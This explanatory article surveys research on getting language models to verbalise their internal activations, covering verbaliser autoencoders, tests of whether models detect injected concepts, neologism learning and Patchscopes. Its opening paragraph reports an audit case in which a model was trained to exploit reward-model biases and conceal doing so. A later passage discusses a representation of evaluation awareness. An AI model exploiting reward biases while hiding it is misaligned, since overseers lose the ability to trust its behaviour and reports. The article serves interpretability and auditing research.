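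Knowledge in the verbaliser also complicates Anthropic's most ambitious test of its autoencoders. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on unrelated text sometimes named the Oxford study, and they helped an automated auditor find the cause of the behaviour. But both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of the altered model, so the verbaliser had also learned about the study and might have described it from memory. Starting the verbaliser from the unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether the descriptions came from the activations or from that memory. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases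 but not the general concept, which is some evidence that the activations mattered.

### Reporting an injected concept

Another approach is to leave the activation in place and ask the model about itself. Lindsey, who used the word "aquariums" to test whether Claude could control its activations, also tested whether it could report a change to them. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept's vector to the activations. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't have found the answer there.

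Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, although a probe for the concept would have found it easily. Without an injection, the production models made no false claims in 100 trials, so their false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting it. Steering a model towards "bread" makes it more likely to say "bread" in any context, including after the words "the injected thought is about". The same ambiguity applies to Patchscopes, because an inserted activation can push the verbaliser towards a word directly. But to say "yes" to the first question, the model needs some signal that its state is unusual. Lindsey notes that the model reported the detection at the start of its answer, before it had written anything that could reveal the concept.

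Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. They counted only coherent answers:

| Model | Detection, best layer | Correct concept, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model claimed an injection in the 30 and 50 trials without one. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that steering accounts for the correct names. In support of this, putting the concept's word in the model's earlier reply improved naming much more than detection. Stopping the injection before the model answered also sharply reduced how often it named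 the right concept.

The detections are partly due to a bias towards answering "yes". At many layers, injections made Qwen just as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. At one of the better settings, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. These rates were lower than the rate for the original question at the same setting, so the bias doesn't explain all of the detections.

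When the models denied an injection, the logit lens often still showed it. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell in the late layers. Injections lowered this ratio on unrelated questions where the answer was clearly no, so a general push towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the rise. A competing "no" therefore seems to override the detection signal before the output. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection is strongest when a model answers as its trained assistant persona, and they attribute the ability largely to post-training.

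Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its internal states when it isn't asked about injections. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depended on an earlier activation. In Anthropic's J-space experiments, a model could also report concepts that researchers had inserted.

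### Teaching the model a new word

Neologism learning gives a concept its own word. The method, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the model frozen and trains only the vector for one new token, here written "~concept". In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers trained this vector for Gemma 3 4B on prompts that end "Give me a ~concept answer", paired with very short answers, and then asked the model for synonyms of the new word.

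One of the synonyms was "lack", which looked like a mistake. The researchers tested it with plug-in evaluation, which means replacing the new word with the synonym and comparing the model's behaviour. When asked for a tiramisu recipe as a "lack answer", Gemma listed three ingredients and the word "Repeat". This was closer in style to the training answers than its response to a request for a single sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave an unusually short recipe when asked for a "lack answer", so the effect partly carried over to another model.

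The example shows that a description can seem wrong to a person and still capture what a vector does to the model. Some descriptions that seem right also include doubtful details. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma wrote that these answers lack understanding of the prompt, but also that they may be random characters. Plug-in evaluation tests the description as a whole, so it may not expose every false detail.

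The new word's vector also differs from the activations that a probe reads. Training shaped the vector to work as an input, whereas the model computes a middle-layer activation for its later layers to use. Success with new words shows that a model can describe some concepts it has learned as vectors, but not that it can describe any concept a probe recovers.

### From a description to a readout mechanism

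If verbalisers can read many kinds of concept, language models may have a general mechanism for turning encoded concepts into words. The best evidence would come from an untrained verbaliser, because training might teach a verbaliser to read a format that the original model couldn't use, just as labels can teach a probe to do so. The verbaliser would also need to succeed on activations from runs in which the model answered wrongly. That would be evidence that the concept was in a form the output could read, and would suggest that the original prompt failed to select it or that a competing answer was stronger.

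Biran and colleagues came closest to such a test when they used Patchscopes on two-step questions that models had answered wrongly, but the extra layers of processing may have produced some of the answers they recovered. A follow-up could insert each activation at its original layer or later, and give the same verbaliser the text without the activation. It could also swap the activations of two items while keeping the question the same. If the activation supplies the answer, the verbaliser's answers should swap too.

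A fluent description provides little evidence without tests like these, because a verbaliser is a language model and can write plausible text about almost any vector. Checking the description against the input text isn't enough, since a verbaliser that only reconstructs the text would pass. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a stronger check for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often when they steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards that representation and less often when they steered away from it, even on benchmarks where the model itself never mentioned testing. This shows that the descriptions respond to the representation, though the researchers don't claim that the frequency of these mentions measures how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

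A probe may still be the better tool when a researcher can already label the concept. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on specific tasks and consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Verbalisers are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.
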